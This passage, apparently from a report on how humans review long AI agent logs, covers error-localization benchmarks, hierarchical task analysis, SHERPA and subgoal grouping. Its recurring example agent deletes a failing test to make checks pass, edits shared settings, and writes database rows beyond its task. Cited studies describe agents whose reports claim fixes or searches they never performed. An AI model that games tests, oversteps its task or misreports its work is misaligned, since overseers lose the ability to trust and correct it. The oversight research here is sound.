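People often disagree about where the error in a run began. Twenty-two computer science students annotated the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each, and 294 runs received more than one annotation in the main round. In 310 comparisons, the two annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Larger groups of steps would therefore hide only a small part of the disagreement. Two experts settled the conflicts, and the final review removed 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity,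 invalid labels or weak evidence.

### Accuracy by method and run length

Zhang and colleagues compared RCTA with five other methods, all using the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method named exactly the right step, first for all runs and then by the number of steps in the run.

| Method | How it reads the log | All | 10–63 | 64–129 | 130–172 | 173–220 | 221–728 |
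| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-at-once | Whole log in one prompt | 7.6 | 21.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Step-by-step | In sequence | 5.3 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Binary search | Repeated halving | 3.4 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| ECHO | Layered context, then a vote | 13.2 | 27.9 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| FALAT | Dependencies between steps | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
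| RCTA | Segments, then selected steps | 24.1 | 34.8 | 18.5 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 23.6 |

Binary search is like opening nested groups based only on time, choosing one half of the run, then half of that, and so on. A run of 145 steps takes seven or eight choices, and one wrong choice misses the error. Binary search's low score suggests that deep nesting is risky when the labels give little guidance.

Every method does best on the shortest runs, but length may not be the reason, because the long runs also come from different kinds of tasks. Within a single kind of task, accuracy didn't consistently fall as the error moved further from the end. In two of the five sources, though, all six methods did worse on the runs with the most text than on those with the least. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also found mixed results, with no clear trend in one dataset but particular difficulty with very long logs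 in another.

RCTA does somewhat better with stronger models. On a sample of 200 runs, 40 from each source, it found the right step in 27.0% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 31.5% with Kimi K3, the best of the five models tested.

### What the ablations test

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. In ablations on the same sample, under slightly different settings, the complete RCTA scored 28.0%. The score fell to 22.0% when evenly spaced excerpts replaced the selected steps and the model got no cues about where the excerpts came from. Removing the earlier handoff instructions gave 24.5%, removing the guidance on reasoning backwards gave 25.0%, and removing the checks on the output gave 26.5%. None of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

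All the versions used the same segments and stored summaries, so the experiment can't show whether cutting at handoffs and verdicts works better than plain windows of 27 steps, or whether the five-step overlap helps. RCTA's lead over the other methods doesn't show this either, because the methods differ in much more than where they cut. A proper test would change only the boundaries, and it would need many runs because the method's answers vary between repetitions. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the complete method on 30 runs, it identified the same step in two repetitions only 50% to 57% of the time.

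In the ablations, the steps selected from summaries included the originating error in 51.0% of runs, compared with 19.5% for evenly spaced excerpts. This is some evidence that summaries help show where to look, although the selection still missed the error in about half of the runs.

The handoff instructions helped most when the error was in an instruction from one agent to another. In those 41 runs, RCTA found the right step 51.2% of the time with the handoff instructions and 24.4% without them. In the other 39 runs that had handoffs, accuracy was the same either way. Zhang and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, but the result makes sense because an instruction can be far from the step that carries it out in the log, and retrieving the instruction puts the two side by side.

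### What the order of steps preserves

A reviewer who opens contiguous groups in sequence sees the whole log in its original order. In the importer run, this matters most at steps 13 to 15, where one test fails, the agent deletes it, and the remaining tests pass. If a display put all the test runs in one group and all the edits in another, the reviewer would see four failures and a success beside a list of edits. Without step numbers or times, the display would not show that the success came directly after the deletion.

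Order also narrows the search for a cause. Whatever made the test fail at step 13 either happened in steps 1 to 12 or existed before the run began. But order doesn't show which of those steps caused the failure.

Finding the earliest error is harder than finding errors in general. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divided research agents' runs into stretches of work and tested how well language models could pick out the faulty ones. The paper's best method scored 54.9% on a measure that combines the share of faulty stretches it found with the share of its picks that were right, but it identified the earliest faulty stretch in only 24.1% of runs.

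### Agents that work in parallel

The order of steps is harder to interpret when several agents work at once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* gives the example of processing a loan application, which might take hundreds of calls spread over several sub-agents. If software sorts all the calls by time, neighbouring steps may be unrelated. A window of five might contain one step from each of five agents, and an agent's edit could be several groups away from the test that checks it. Rules that start a new group when the activity changes have the same problem if each group must be contiguous. *AgentPProf* (2026), for example, repeatedly divides a log into consecutive intervals, so two tasks that alternate in the log can't each have their own interval.

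Wang and colleagues rebuilt the order of steps in nested logs, where a manager agent calls sub-agents, by expanding each sub-agent's actions and treating the manager's messages mainly as summaries. This makes each agent's work easier to follow, but if two sub-agents ran at the same time, any single sequence can mislead readers about which acted first. Suppose a second agent had been editing parser.py while the first ran the tests at step 13. Placing all of the second agent's work after step 13 would make it look as if its edit couldn't have affected the test results.

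A display can avoid this by giving each agent its own column on a shared time axis and grouping the steps within each column. The log then has to record when each step started and ended. With only one timestamp per step, the reviewer can't tell whether the edit to parser.py finished before the tests read the file.

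## Hierarchical task analysis: dividing work by goals

Rules based on time group steps without regard to their purpose. Ergonomists, who study how people work with equipment, have divided work by its purpose since the 1960s, using a method called hierarchical task analysis. The analyst starts with the goal of a job, divides it into subgoals, and keeps dividing until more detail wouldn't help. A reviewer could do this for an agent's task before opening the log, and then compare what the agent did with what the task required.

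### Origins in factory training

John Annett and K. D. Duncan set out hierarchical task analysis in a 1967 paper on training. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003), Annett recounts that the method grew out of work on training operators in steel and petrochemical plants. The older time-and-motion methods recorded a worker's movements, which reveal little about a job that is mostly monitoring a process and deciding what to do. Annett also points out that people can reach the same goal in different ways, so a list of actions can mislead anyone who doesn't know what the actions were for. A raw agent log can mislead readers in the same way, because it lists actions without their goals.

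Stanton (2006) reports in *Hierarchical task analysis* that the method had been in continuous use for more than 30 years, with applications including interface design, error prediction and workload assessment.

### Goals, operations and plans

The analyst first writes the overall goal as the desired end state. For the importer task, "the importer stores invoice dates correctly" is a goal, while "edit the parser" is only one way to reach it. A goal can have several conditions, such as reaching a destination with little effort and without injury. An agent's task nearly always has an unwritten condition to leave everything else unchanged.

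The analyst then divides the goal into operations. Each operation has its own goal, an input (the circumstances in which it is needed), an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. In a test run, for example, the input is a changed file, the action is the test command, and the feedback is the test result. The operations under one goal must form a partition of the work, meaning that they don't overlap and that together they cover everything the goal requires.

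A plan specifies when to carry out each operation. It may call for a fixed order, a choice that depends on circumstances, or operations that must happen at the same time. Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout in which the cashier sets up the till at the start of the shift, deals with customers, and closes the till at the end. The cashier cleans the conveyor belt only after a spillage, and calls the supervisor only for a problem the cashier can't solve. Without the plan, an observer might think the cashier had missed a step by not cleaning the belt when nothing had spilled.

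Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty's *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart* (2013) shows the procedure as a loop. The analyst states the operations and the plan, checks whether they adequately describe the goal above them, and revises them if they don't. The analyst then decides whether to divide each operation further.

### When to stop dividing

Under Annett and Duncan's stop rule, the analyst stops dividing an operation when p × c is acceptably low, where p is the estimated probability that the operation fails and c is the estimated cost if it does. Annett admits that analysts often have no data and must guess both numbers.

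The table applies the rule to two parts of the importer task, using invented numbers. The cost is the staff time needed to fix a failure, and the analyst accepts an expected loss of up to 10 minutes per operation.

| Operation | p | c (minutes) | p × c | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the parser | 0.20 | 30 | 6 | Stop |
| Write invoices to the database | 0.05 | 600 | 30 | Divide |
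| – Connect to the right database | 0.01 | 900 | 9 | Stop |
| – Prepare correct rows | 0.03 | 600 | 18 | Divide |
| – Write each row only once | 0.01 | 300 | 3 | Stop |

A mistake in the parser is four times as likely as a mistake in the database write but does a twentieth of the damage, so the analyst leaves the parser edit whole. The database write needs at least two rounds of division. When two operations are equally likely to fail, the one whose failure does more damage stays above the limit through more rounds, so the analyst divides it into smaller pieces.

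Dividing an operation shows where the risk is but doesn't reduce it. The three parts of the database write still add up to 30 minutes, and if the analyst kept dividing, every part would eventually fall below the limit. Annett's second reason to stop dividing is that the analyst has found the source of error and can propose a remedy. In "prepare correct rows", the source might be the date format, and the remedy might be to compare one stored date with the original invoice.

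The rule also depends on accurate estimates. The 30-minute estimate for the parser holds only if a test catches the mistake, and in the example run the agent deletes that test. If wrong dates went unnoticed until they had wasted 600 minutes, the product would be 120, and the parser edit would need more division than the database write.

Annett contrasts the stop rule with the common armed forces practice of using a fixed number of levels, such as job, task and sub-task. Fixed levels describe some parts in too much detail and others in too little. A display that shows agent steps at the same depth everywhere has this problem. Under the stop rule, a dozen file reads could share one group, while each write to a live database would get its own.

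### Predicting errors with SHERPA

D. E. Embrey introduced the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) in 1986, and engineers first used it in the nuclear and petrochemical industries. It starts with the lowest-level operations of the divided task. The analyst assigns each operation to one of five types, goes through a fixed list of errors for that type, and keeps those that could credibly happen. *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, gives the full list of 24 error classes. The last column of the table adds examples from the importer task.

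| Type | Error classes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Too long or short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; omitted; incomplete; right operation on wrong object; wrong operation on right object; wrong operation on wrong object | The agent changes settings that other projects share |
| Retrieval | Information not obtained; wrong; incomplete | The agent never finds out which date format the invoices use |
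| Checking | Omitted; incomplete; mistimed; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; wrong check on wrong object | The agent confirms that the rows exist but not that their dates are right |
| Selection | Omitted; wrong | The agent picks the day-first reading of a date |
| Communication | Not communicated; wrong; incomplete | The final report leaves out the deleted test |

For each credible error, the analyst notes the consequences, the later operation, if any, at which someone could still recover, a rough probability and severity, and a possible remedy. One entry for an airliner describes a pilot who enters the desired speed with the heading knob. The autopilot then treats that number as a compass heading and starts to turn, and the aircraft leaves its approach path. Of the 46 pilots in the study, 78% said they had turned the wrong one of these two knobs themselves.

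Some of SHERPA's error classes, such as "misaligned", suit physical controls such as levers better than software. More importantly for a reviewer, the classes only describe ways an expected operation can go wrong. They don't cover extra operations that the task never called for, such as an unrequested package installation. SHERPA should therefore help more with tracing errors than with listing side effects.

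### How far analysts agree, and how often they are right

Harris and colleagues trained eight graduate engineers, none of them an expert in aviation or human factors, and had them predict pilots' errors during an automatic landing. The engineers did this twice, four weeks apart. The researchers separately asked pilots which errors they had made or knew of, and compared the two lists using a sensitivity score:

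S = ½ × [H/(H + M) + 1 − F/(F + R)]

H is the number of errors correctly predicted, M the number missed, F the number of false alarms and R the number of errors that the analyst rightly did not predict. Perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. The engineers averaged 0.68 the first time and 0.71 the second. Each engineer's two sets of predictions correlated at about 0.7.

The paper gives no coefficient for agreement between engineers, but their results differ widely. In the second round, one engineer predicted 98 of 104 errors with 116 false alarms, while another predicted 44 with 27 false alarms. Much of the difference probably comes from how readily each person called an error credible, since they had the same training and task description.

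The pooled result looks far better. Together, the engineers predicted 52 of the 57 errors that pilots reported, with only four false alarms, for a score above 0.9. But each engineer had at least 27 false alarms, and combining their predictions can't remove any, so the pooled comparison must have counted errors in some other way. The researchers also based most of the pilots' questionnaire on the same task analysis that they gave the engineers, which makes a match more likely.

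Stanton and Baber used a more independent check in *Error by design*. Observers watched 75 people buy from a chocolate vending machine and recorded nine types of error. Students who used SHERPA predicted more of these than students who had only been taught about human error in general. The SHERPA users also raised more false alarms than students using a different structured method, and Stanton and Baber warn that too many false alarms could ruin a method's credibility. When students repeated their analyses, the correlations between occasions were only 0.4 to 0.6. In an earlier study of ticket machines on the London Underground, an expert using SHERPA did better, predicting 12 types of error, of which nine occurred.

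In the landing study and the vending-machine comparison, the researchers supplied the finished tree of goals. The results therefore don't show whether two people would draw the same tree, which a reviewer needs to know. Annett describes an experiment in which students analysed making tea or painting a door after some training. They did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy, and better training helped but didn't solve the problem. In a survey of 30 professional analyses from the defence industry, only half stated a stop rule. In *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, Stanton (2016) was still calling for more validation studies half a century after the method appeared.

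### Matching a finished run to an expected tree

Suppose a reviewer has the instruction for the importer task but hasn't opened the log. The reviewer first writes down the expected goals and a plan: do 1, alternate between 2.1 and 2.2 until the tests pass, do 3, go back to 2 if the date is wrong, and finish with 4. The reviewer then reads the log and assigns each step to a goal.

| Expected goal | Matching steps |
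| --- | --- |
| 1.1 The agent knows what the bug report describes | 1 |
| 1.2 The agent knows which code handles dates | 2, 3, 4 |
| 1.3 The agent knows which date format the invoices use | None |
| 2.1 The parser reads that format | 6, 12 |
| 2.2 All the existing tests pass | 5, 7, 10, 13, 15 |
| 3 A sample invoice gives the right date, and shared data stays as it was | 16, 17 |
| 4.1 Colleagues have the repaired code | 19 |
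| 4.2 Whoever gave the instruction knows what changed | 20 |
| No expected goal | 8, 9, 11, 14, 18 |

Each step appears once, although goals 2.1 and 2.2 gather their steps from different parts of the log. The last row lists possible side effects: the edit to ci.yml, the package installation, the deleted test, the changelog entry and one harmless database read. The 40 database rows are not on this list because step 16 serves goal 3. The reviewer catches them only because goal 3 also requires that shared data stay as it was. Wording matters just as much for the deleted test, because step 14 would match goal 2.2 if that goal were worded as "the tests pass".

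Goal 1.3 has no steps, so it is a possible omission. Step 8 doesn't count as a late attempt at it, because the agent was reading rows that the importer had already stored, and the plan puts goal 1.3 before any edit to the parser. This gap leads to the originating error, step 6. A reviewer who checked only the unmatched steps would miss that error, because step 6 matches goal 2.1 and looks like normal progress.

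The example benefits from hindsight, since a reviewer who didn't think of goal 1.3 would see no gap. SHERPA's retrieval errors could help, because they prompt the reviewer to ask what information the agent needed before each edit. The person who wrote the instruction can also check the tree, much as Annett advises analysts to go back to the people who know the job.

The closest precedent is Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), the other structured method that Stanton and Baber tested. The analyst lists the states a machine can be in and classifies every move between them as impossible, legal (it fits the tree's description of error-free use) or illegal (it is possible but doesn't lead to the desired outcome). Because TAFEI predicts errors on a machine with a handful of states, its results are weak evidence about matching the log of an agent that can run almost any command.

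The method is also slow and labour-intensive for large or intricate tasks, according to *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the American health research agency AHRQ. The effort is easier to justify when several runs share one task, as in METR's evaluations, because they can all use the same tree.

### When the agent changes its plan

One objection is that such a tree describes how work should go. *The development and testing of a semi-automated Hierarchical Task Analysis process* defines the goals as what a person is "expected to do", but agents often change course when they learn something new. For instance, an agent that finds the date bug in an outside library would have good reason to leave the parser alone and install a newer version of the library.

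Plans can partly allow for this by including conditions. Annett tells analysts to ask what might happen as well as what should, and a reviewer could add "if the fault is in a library, update the library" before reading the log. The reviewer can't foresee every departure from the plan, but an unforeseen one means that the agent either learned something the reviewer didn't know or did something the task didn't need. To find out which, the reviewer can look for a reason in the steps just before the departure. Before the installation at step 11, the log shows only a failed test run, which doesn't explain why the agent needed a new package.

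This works only if the reviewer keeps the original tree. A reviewer who revises it while reading can easily add a goal such as "test settings are up to date", which makes the edit to ci.yml look expected. Marking which goals were added later avoids this.

The reply is weaker for runs that leave the expected goals early and never return to them. If 150 of 200 steps match no expected goal, the reviewer learns little more than that the plan changed. Subgoals extracted from the log itself would better describe what the agent was trying to do.

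## Grouping steps by subgoal

A subgoal is an intermediate result that the agent pursues to complete the task. Grouping by subgoal presents every step as serving one of these results, which makes a long log much easier to follow. It also makes side effects easier to miss, because an unrequested change then appears to serve a subgoal too.

### Five subgoals in eight blocks

The table shows one reasonable way to divide the importer run by subgoal.

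| Subgoal | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the bug | 1–5 |
| Correct the parser | 6–7 and 11–13 |
| Get the last test to pass | 9–10 and 14–15 |
| Check real invoices | 8 and 16–17 |
| Deliver the repair | 18–20 |

The agent leaves three of these subgoals and returns to them later, so the five subgoals occupy eight contiguous blocks. A display can show the eight blocks in order, which splits each of those three subgoals in two, or show five complete groups, which puts some steps out of log order.

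The five groups work better for tracing the error. "Correct the parser" has only five steps, including the wrong assumption (step 6), the second edit that leaves it in place (step 12) and the failing test that exposes it (step 13). In the log, six steps separate the assumption from that failure. But the group ends with the failing test. The agent responded by deleting the test, and that step is in another group, which starts at step 9. A compromise is to keep the eight blocks in order and mark the repeats, for example "Correct the parser (2 of 2)", with a link to the first part.

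Some of these assignments are guesses. The log contains no reason for the agent's edit to ci.yml at step 9, when several tests were still failing. The edit is under "Get the last test to pass" because a test run follows it and no other subgoal fits better. Steps 8, 9, 11, 14 and 18 stood out when a reviewer matched the same run to an expected tree, because they matched no goal in it. They don't stand out in this grouping because each has been assigned a purpose.

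### Plans that the agent declares

Software can get subgoals from the agent itself, by reading what it wrote before it acted. *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes this easy by prompting the agent to name a subgoal before taking any action. The steps that follow belong to that subgoal until the agent decides the subgoal is achieved. The program then replaces those steps in the agent's prompt with a summary, and the agent can retrieve the full steps if it needs them. This produces contiguous groups of steps, each labeled before its first step, so hindsight can't have influenced the labels.

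Hu and colleagues built this method to help the agent rather than a reviewer. On five simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and changing a tyre, it raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 21% to 42%. When they removed the agent's option to retrieve old steps, the success rate fell by 10 percentage points. The summaries apparently left out details that mattered later, even though the same model wrote and read them. A reviewer who relies on such summaries could have the same problem.

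Most agents don't have to name their subgoals, and their plans are looser. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 2,646 contained both a log and a plan that the researchers could extract. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they planned.

Some agents also have two plans, a task list and a prose description of the next few steps. In 535 sessions with both, the two had little in common. Agents typically wrote the task list early, using terms from the user's request, and the prose later, using terms from the code they had read by then. Software that groups steps by plan has to choose one, or use the task list for large groups and the prose for smaller groups within those.

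When a label taken from the agent's plan is wrong, it typically describes work the agent intended but didn't do. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, how far an agent departed from its plan had no relation to whether the developer later changed or removed its code, so a departure is not a sign of bad work.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

Agents also describe their work when they finish, and software could use that description to name the groups. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,115 sessions and found that the claims in these final reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action in the log. Its average F1 score was 0.202, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the real actions the model recovered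 with the share of its guesses that were right.

The 9.4% figure makes the reports look worse than they are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. "I updated all the tests" counts as one edit even if it covers ten, so four claims can cover at most four of 59 actions. A follow-up, *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), argues for assessing what a report conveys about the state of the task as well as which actions it mentions, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. A report on the importer run would be very useful even if it mentioned only the changed settings, the deleted test and the database rows, which account for three of the 20 steps.

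One of the study's measurements failed its validation check. A language model had judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The researchers judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The two sets of judgments agreed on 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.185 (1 is perfect agreement). The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. In one rejected claim, the report stated that all tests passed, but the agent had searched the test files without running them.

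Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They keep the 9.4%, although it depends partly on the same model, because a lenient model could only credit reports with mentioning more actions than they did. This reasoning is mostly convincing, but the model was stricter than the hand check in seven of the 99 cases.

The study also tested whether reports drift back towards the original plan. The researchers reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

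Rep = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|.

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |R| is the length of the report's sequence. A positive value means the report fits the plan better than the log. Across 2,327 sessions, the median was zero and 38.7% of values were positive, so reports don't generally drift back to the plan. But the value tended to be higher in sessions where the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the largest departures, reports tended to fit the abandoned plan better than the actual work.

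Part of this pattern may be an artifact of the formula, because a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but that control wouldn't fully remove the effect. If the pattern is real, labels based on the final report are least reliable for runs that changed course.

Reports can also be wrong about results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a fix for missing database tables. The agent had changed the code, but its new routine discarded every SQL statement (the commands that would create the tables). The user discovered this only by checking. "Fixed missing tables" would have been a natural but false label for those steps.

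### Instructions to sub-agents

When a main agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, the log contains an instruction, the sub-agent's steps and a reply. Software can group everything between the instruction and the reply and use the instruction as the label. If the sub-agent delegates part of its own work, those steps form a smaller group inside the first. The log shows where each group begins and ends, but this method can't divide a run by a single agent, such as the importer run.

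An instruction describes what the main agent wanted, based on what it believed at the time, and the sub-agent may believe something else. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that solve grid puzzles. In each pair, a planner sets subgoals and an actor carries them out. Both agents reported the state of the puzzle in a fixed format, so a program could detect contradictions. In one puzzle, the actor thought a box was one column further right than it was, pushed right twice and got stuck.

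Contradictions were common even when the actor followed its instructions. Of the runs in which it pursued every subgoal it received, 82.9% contained at least one contradiction. In those runs, the instructions would have accurately labeled what the actor was trying to do but would not have shown the disagreement.

Li and colleagues also report contradictions in 85% of failed runs, while the actor didn't pursue its subgoal in 31.1%. A language model classified the runs, and a contradiction in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. The researchers got better evidence from an experiment in which they gave one pair of models the correct state of the puzzle. Contradictions at handovers fell from 61.9% to 7.3%, and the success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because correct information would also help two agents that shared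 the same mistake.

A sub-agent's reply can also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues describe a research run in which the main agent asked a sub-agent to find a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. The sub-agent claimed to have found a match through a comprehensive search, but the log shows no tool calls by it. The main agent accepted the match, added that it had verified everything, and gave an answer that happened to be correct. Grouping steps by delegation would be useful here because the display would show that the sub-agent replied without making any tool calls.

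### A fixed list of phases

Software can also sort steps into a fixed list of phases using rules, without reading any statement of purpose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, do this for agents that repair programs. Their system, Graphectory, has three phases: localization (finding the fault), patching (changing the code) and validation (checking the change). Two of the researchers and a language model went through the agents' tools and decided which phases each tool could belong to. Many tools fit more than one, so the program also looks at the type of file and at what the agent did earlier:

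- An edit to an ordinary file is patching.
- An edit to a test file is localization before the first patch and validation after it.
- A test run or a Python script is localization before the first patch and validation after it.
- Reading or searching is validation if it involves a test file and comes after a patch, and localization otherwise.
- Commands that fit none of the phases are "general".

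These rules are fast and always give the same answer for the same run. Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs in under four minutes. The runs came from two agent programs, each running four language models on 500 real bug reports.

In the importer run, the rules would sensibly put steps 1 to 5 in localization and both edits to parser.py in patching. They would also put the edit to ci.yml in patching, because ci.yml is not a test file. They would put the deletion of the failing test in validation, because it is an edit to a test file after a patch, even though it removed a check. Fixed phases typically fail in this way because the rules use only the type of command, the type of file and the position in the run, which don't show whether an edit made a test stricter or removed it.

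Phases also recur within a run. If the database reads and the package installation count as general steps, and the program skips general steps as Graphectory's summaries do, the importer run becomes L P V P V P V P, where each letter stands for an unbroken stretch of one phase. Its eight stretches are close to the average of 8.39 in the 4,000 runs. A run that found the fault, fixed it and checked the fix would have three, and the longest sequence had 188. A display with one group per phase would therefore have to reorder the steps in most runs.

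A list of phases makes it obvious when a run skipped one. Liu and colleagues compare two runs that repaired the same bug. One alternated between localization and patching and then validated its patch. The other took six localization steps, made one patch and submitted it without running any test. Checking for missing phases would not flag the importer run, though, because localization, patching and validation all appear in the expected order.

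*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents a display that colours each action by phase. It shows repeated uses of the same command as one item, which can have two colours if the agent used the command both before and after the first patch. Five people used it to find runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a thought longer than 700 characters. They gave 21 correct answers out of 25 with the display and two out of 25 with a command-line viewer. But everyone used the command-line viewer first, and none of the tasks involved judging whether a step was a mistake. The test shows that the display is good for searching, but it provides little evidence about phases.

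### Dividing a finished log with a language model

A language model can read the whole log after the run, work out what the agent was pursuing at each point, and group the steps under labels specific to that run. The agent doesn't need to have stated a plan. LongRCA Bench merges segments into phases this way.

The model may drop, repeat or alter steps as it writes out the groups. Li and colleagues guard against this in a method that turns existing runs into training data. A model divides each run into subgoals and adds the messages that a planner and an actor might have exchanged. A program then compares the actions in the result with those in the original and rejects the run if the two sequences differ. A display could use the same test with little computation to ensure that every step appears once and in order, though the test can't check whether the subgoals are right.

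When a model labels steps by subgoal, its typical error is to give the agent a plausible purpose it never had. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model list the intentions that agents had stated in their own words. In a manual check of 50 passages, 33 of the 171 intentions it listed weren't in the text. The model had inferred some of them from the description of a fix. This step still passed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so an error rate of about one in five may be normal for careful work of this kind. Labelling a group is harder because the agent may not have stated any purpose. A model could easily label step 9 of the importer run "Update test settings", which would make an unexplained edit look routine.

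Specific instructions about boundaries should make the divisions more consistent. Wang and colleagues start a new group when the agent changes what it is searching for, the candidate answers it is considering, the time period, the criterion it is checking or the objective of its reasoning. Rewording a query or retrying a failed call doesn't start a new group. People reviewed unusual cases and a sample of the others before any boundary changed. These signals suit research questions, but only changes of objective and of checking criterion would apply in the importer run.

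### Where errors occur in research runs

Wang and colleagues used these groups to build TELBench, a benchmark for locating errors. They collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 research questions to two agent programs, each with three language models. For each run, two language models proposed which groups were faulty, and two experts checked the proposals and added any faulty groups the models had missed. A group counted as faulty if it introduced, relied on or repeated a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the path to the answer. Dead ends and mistakes that the agent corrected did not count.

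The experts found at least one faulty group in each of 1,890 runs. TELBench contains 1,000 of these runs, which average about 12 groups each. Wang and colleagues chose runs with stable boundaries and errors that a reader could verify from the log, so the benchmark probably makes research runs look easier to divide than they are.

The researchers also assigned each group in the full collection to one of eight stages of work. Searching was the most common stage, but only 2.9% of the search groups were faulty. The rate was 60.5% for groups where the agent compared candidates or committed to one, and 51.8% for groups where it wrote its final answer. A reviewer who has time to open only a few groups from a research run should probably start with those where the agent made a decision.

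A final answer that repeats an earlier mistake also counts as faulty, so the high rate for final answers doesn't mean that errors begin there. In one run, the agent had to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions. It settled on the wrong match in the first group, treated it as a strong candidate in the third, applied a condition about the loser to the winner in the seventh, and gave its answer in the eighth. All four groups count as faulty, but the error began in the first. Most of the simpler automatic methods mainly identified the seventh, where the contradiction is visible, much as a reviewer of the importer run might stop at the deleted test.

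The experts found at least one faulty group in 36.9% of the successful runs and 97.3% of the failed ones. The annotation screen showed the correct answer, which may have made the experts more suspicious of failed runs. Even so, a reader who leaves every group closed because the result was correct will sometimes miss errors.

### Labels that state a purpose and hide an effect

"Get the last test to pass" is a true label for steps 9, 10, 14 and 15 of the importer run, since the agent pursued that result and every remaining test passes at step 15. But two of the four steps, the edit to the shared ci.yml and the deletion of the test, are side effects that a reader couldn't infer from the label. The same label would fit just as well if the agent had corrected the date format instead.

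"Check real invoices" is similarly misleading. It sounds as if the agent only read something, but step 16 wrote 40 rows to the staging database. The three most important side effects in this run all fall under these two labels, so a reviewer who trusted the labels could approve the run without learning about any of those side effects.

More careful wording of the subgoal would not solve this. A subgoal is a result, and an agent can reach the same result through changes that a reviewer would welcome or would reject. Whether a label can describe those changes also depends on its source. Declared plans and instructions to sub-agents are written before the work starts, so they can't describe its effects. Phase names are the same in every run, so they can't describe what a particular run changed. A language model that reads the finished log has the information about what changed, but its prompt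 has to ask for changes as well as purposes, and the model can still leave a change out.

A more dependable method is to keep the subgoal and have the software add a list of changes from its own records. The label might read "Get the last test to pass (changed ci.yml, removed lines from the test file)". The subgoal makes the group easy to understand, and the changes give the reviewer a reason to open the group.

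### Measuring agreement with WindowDiff

The developer of a grouping tool will want to know how closely its groups match those of a careful person. WindowDiff, a score from research on dividing texts into topics, compares two divisions of the same sequence. A program slides a window along the sequence and counts how many boundaries each division has inside it. Whenever the two counts differ, it records a disagreement. For N steps and a window of width k,

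WindowDiff = (1/(N − k)) × Σ [b₁(i, i + k) ≠ b₂(i, i + k)], summed over i = 1, …, N − k.

Here b₁ and b₂ are the numbers of boundaries between step i and step i + k in the two divisions. The square bracket equals 1 if the numbers differ and 0 otherwise. A score of 0 means that the numbers match in every window, and a score of 1 means that they differ in every window. A slightly misplaced boundary raises the score less than a badly misplaced one, because some windows contain both the correct and the misplaced positions, and in those windows the error doesn't change the count.

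The eight blocks of the importer run are the reference, with boundaries after steps 5, 7, 8, 10, 13, 15 and 17. With k = 2, there are 18 positions to compare. At position 7, for example, the comparison window runs from step 7 to step 9 and contains two reference boundaries. Dividing the run into five-step blocks puts no boundary there, so this position counts as a disagreement.

| Division | Boundaries after steps | Positions that differ | Score |
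| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows of five | 5, 10, 15 | 6, 7, 8, 12, 13, 16, 17 | 7/18 ≈ 0.39 |
| Windows of four | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 17 | 10/18 ≈ 0.56 |
| A cut after each test run | 5, 7, 10, 13, 15 | 7, 8, 16, 17 | 4/18 ≈ 0.22 |
| The eight blocks, with steps 9 and 14 on their own | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 13, 14, 15, 17 | 8, 9, 13, 14 | 4/18 ≈ 0.22 |

Five-step windows do better than four-step windows because all three of their boundaries happen to match reference boundaries. Cutting after each test run does even better, though it uses no information about subgoals.

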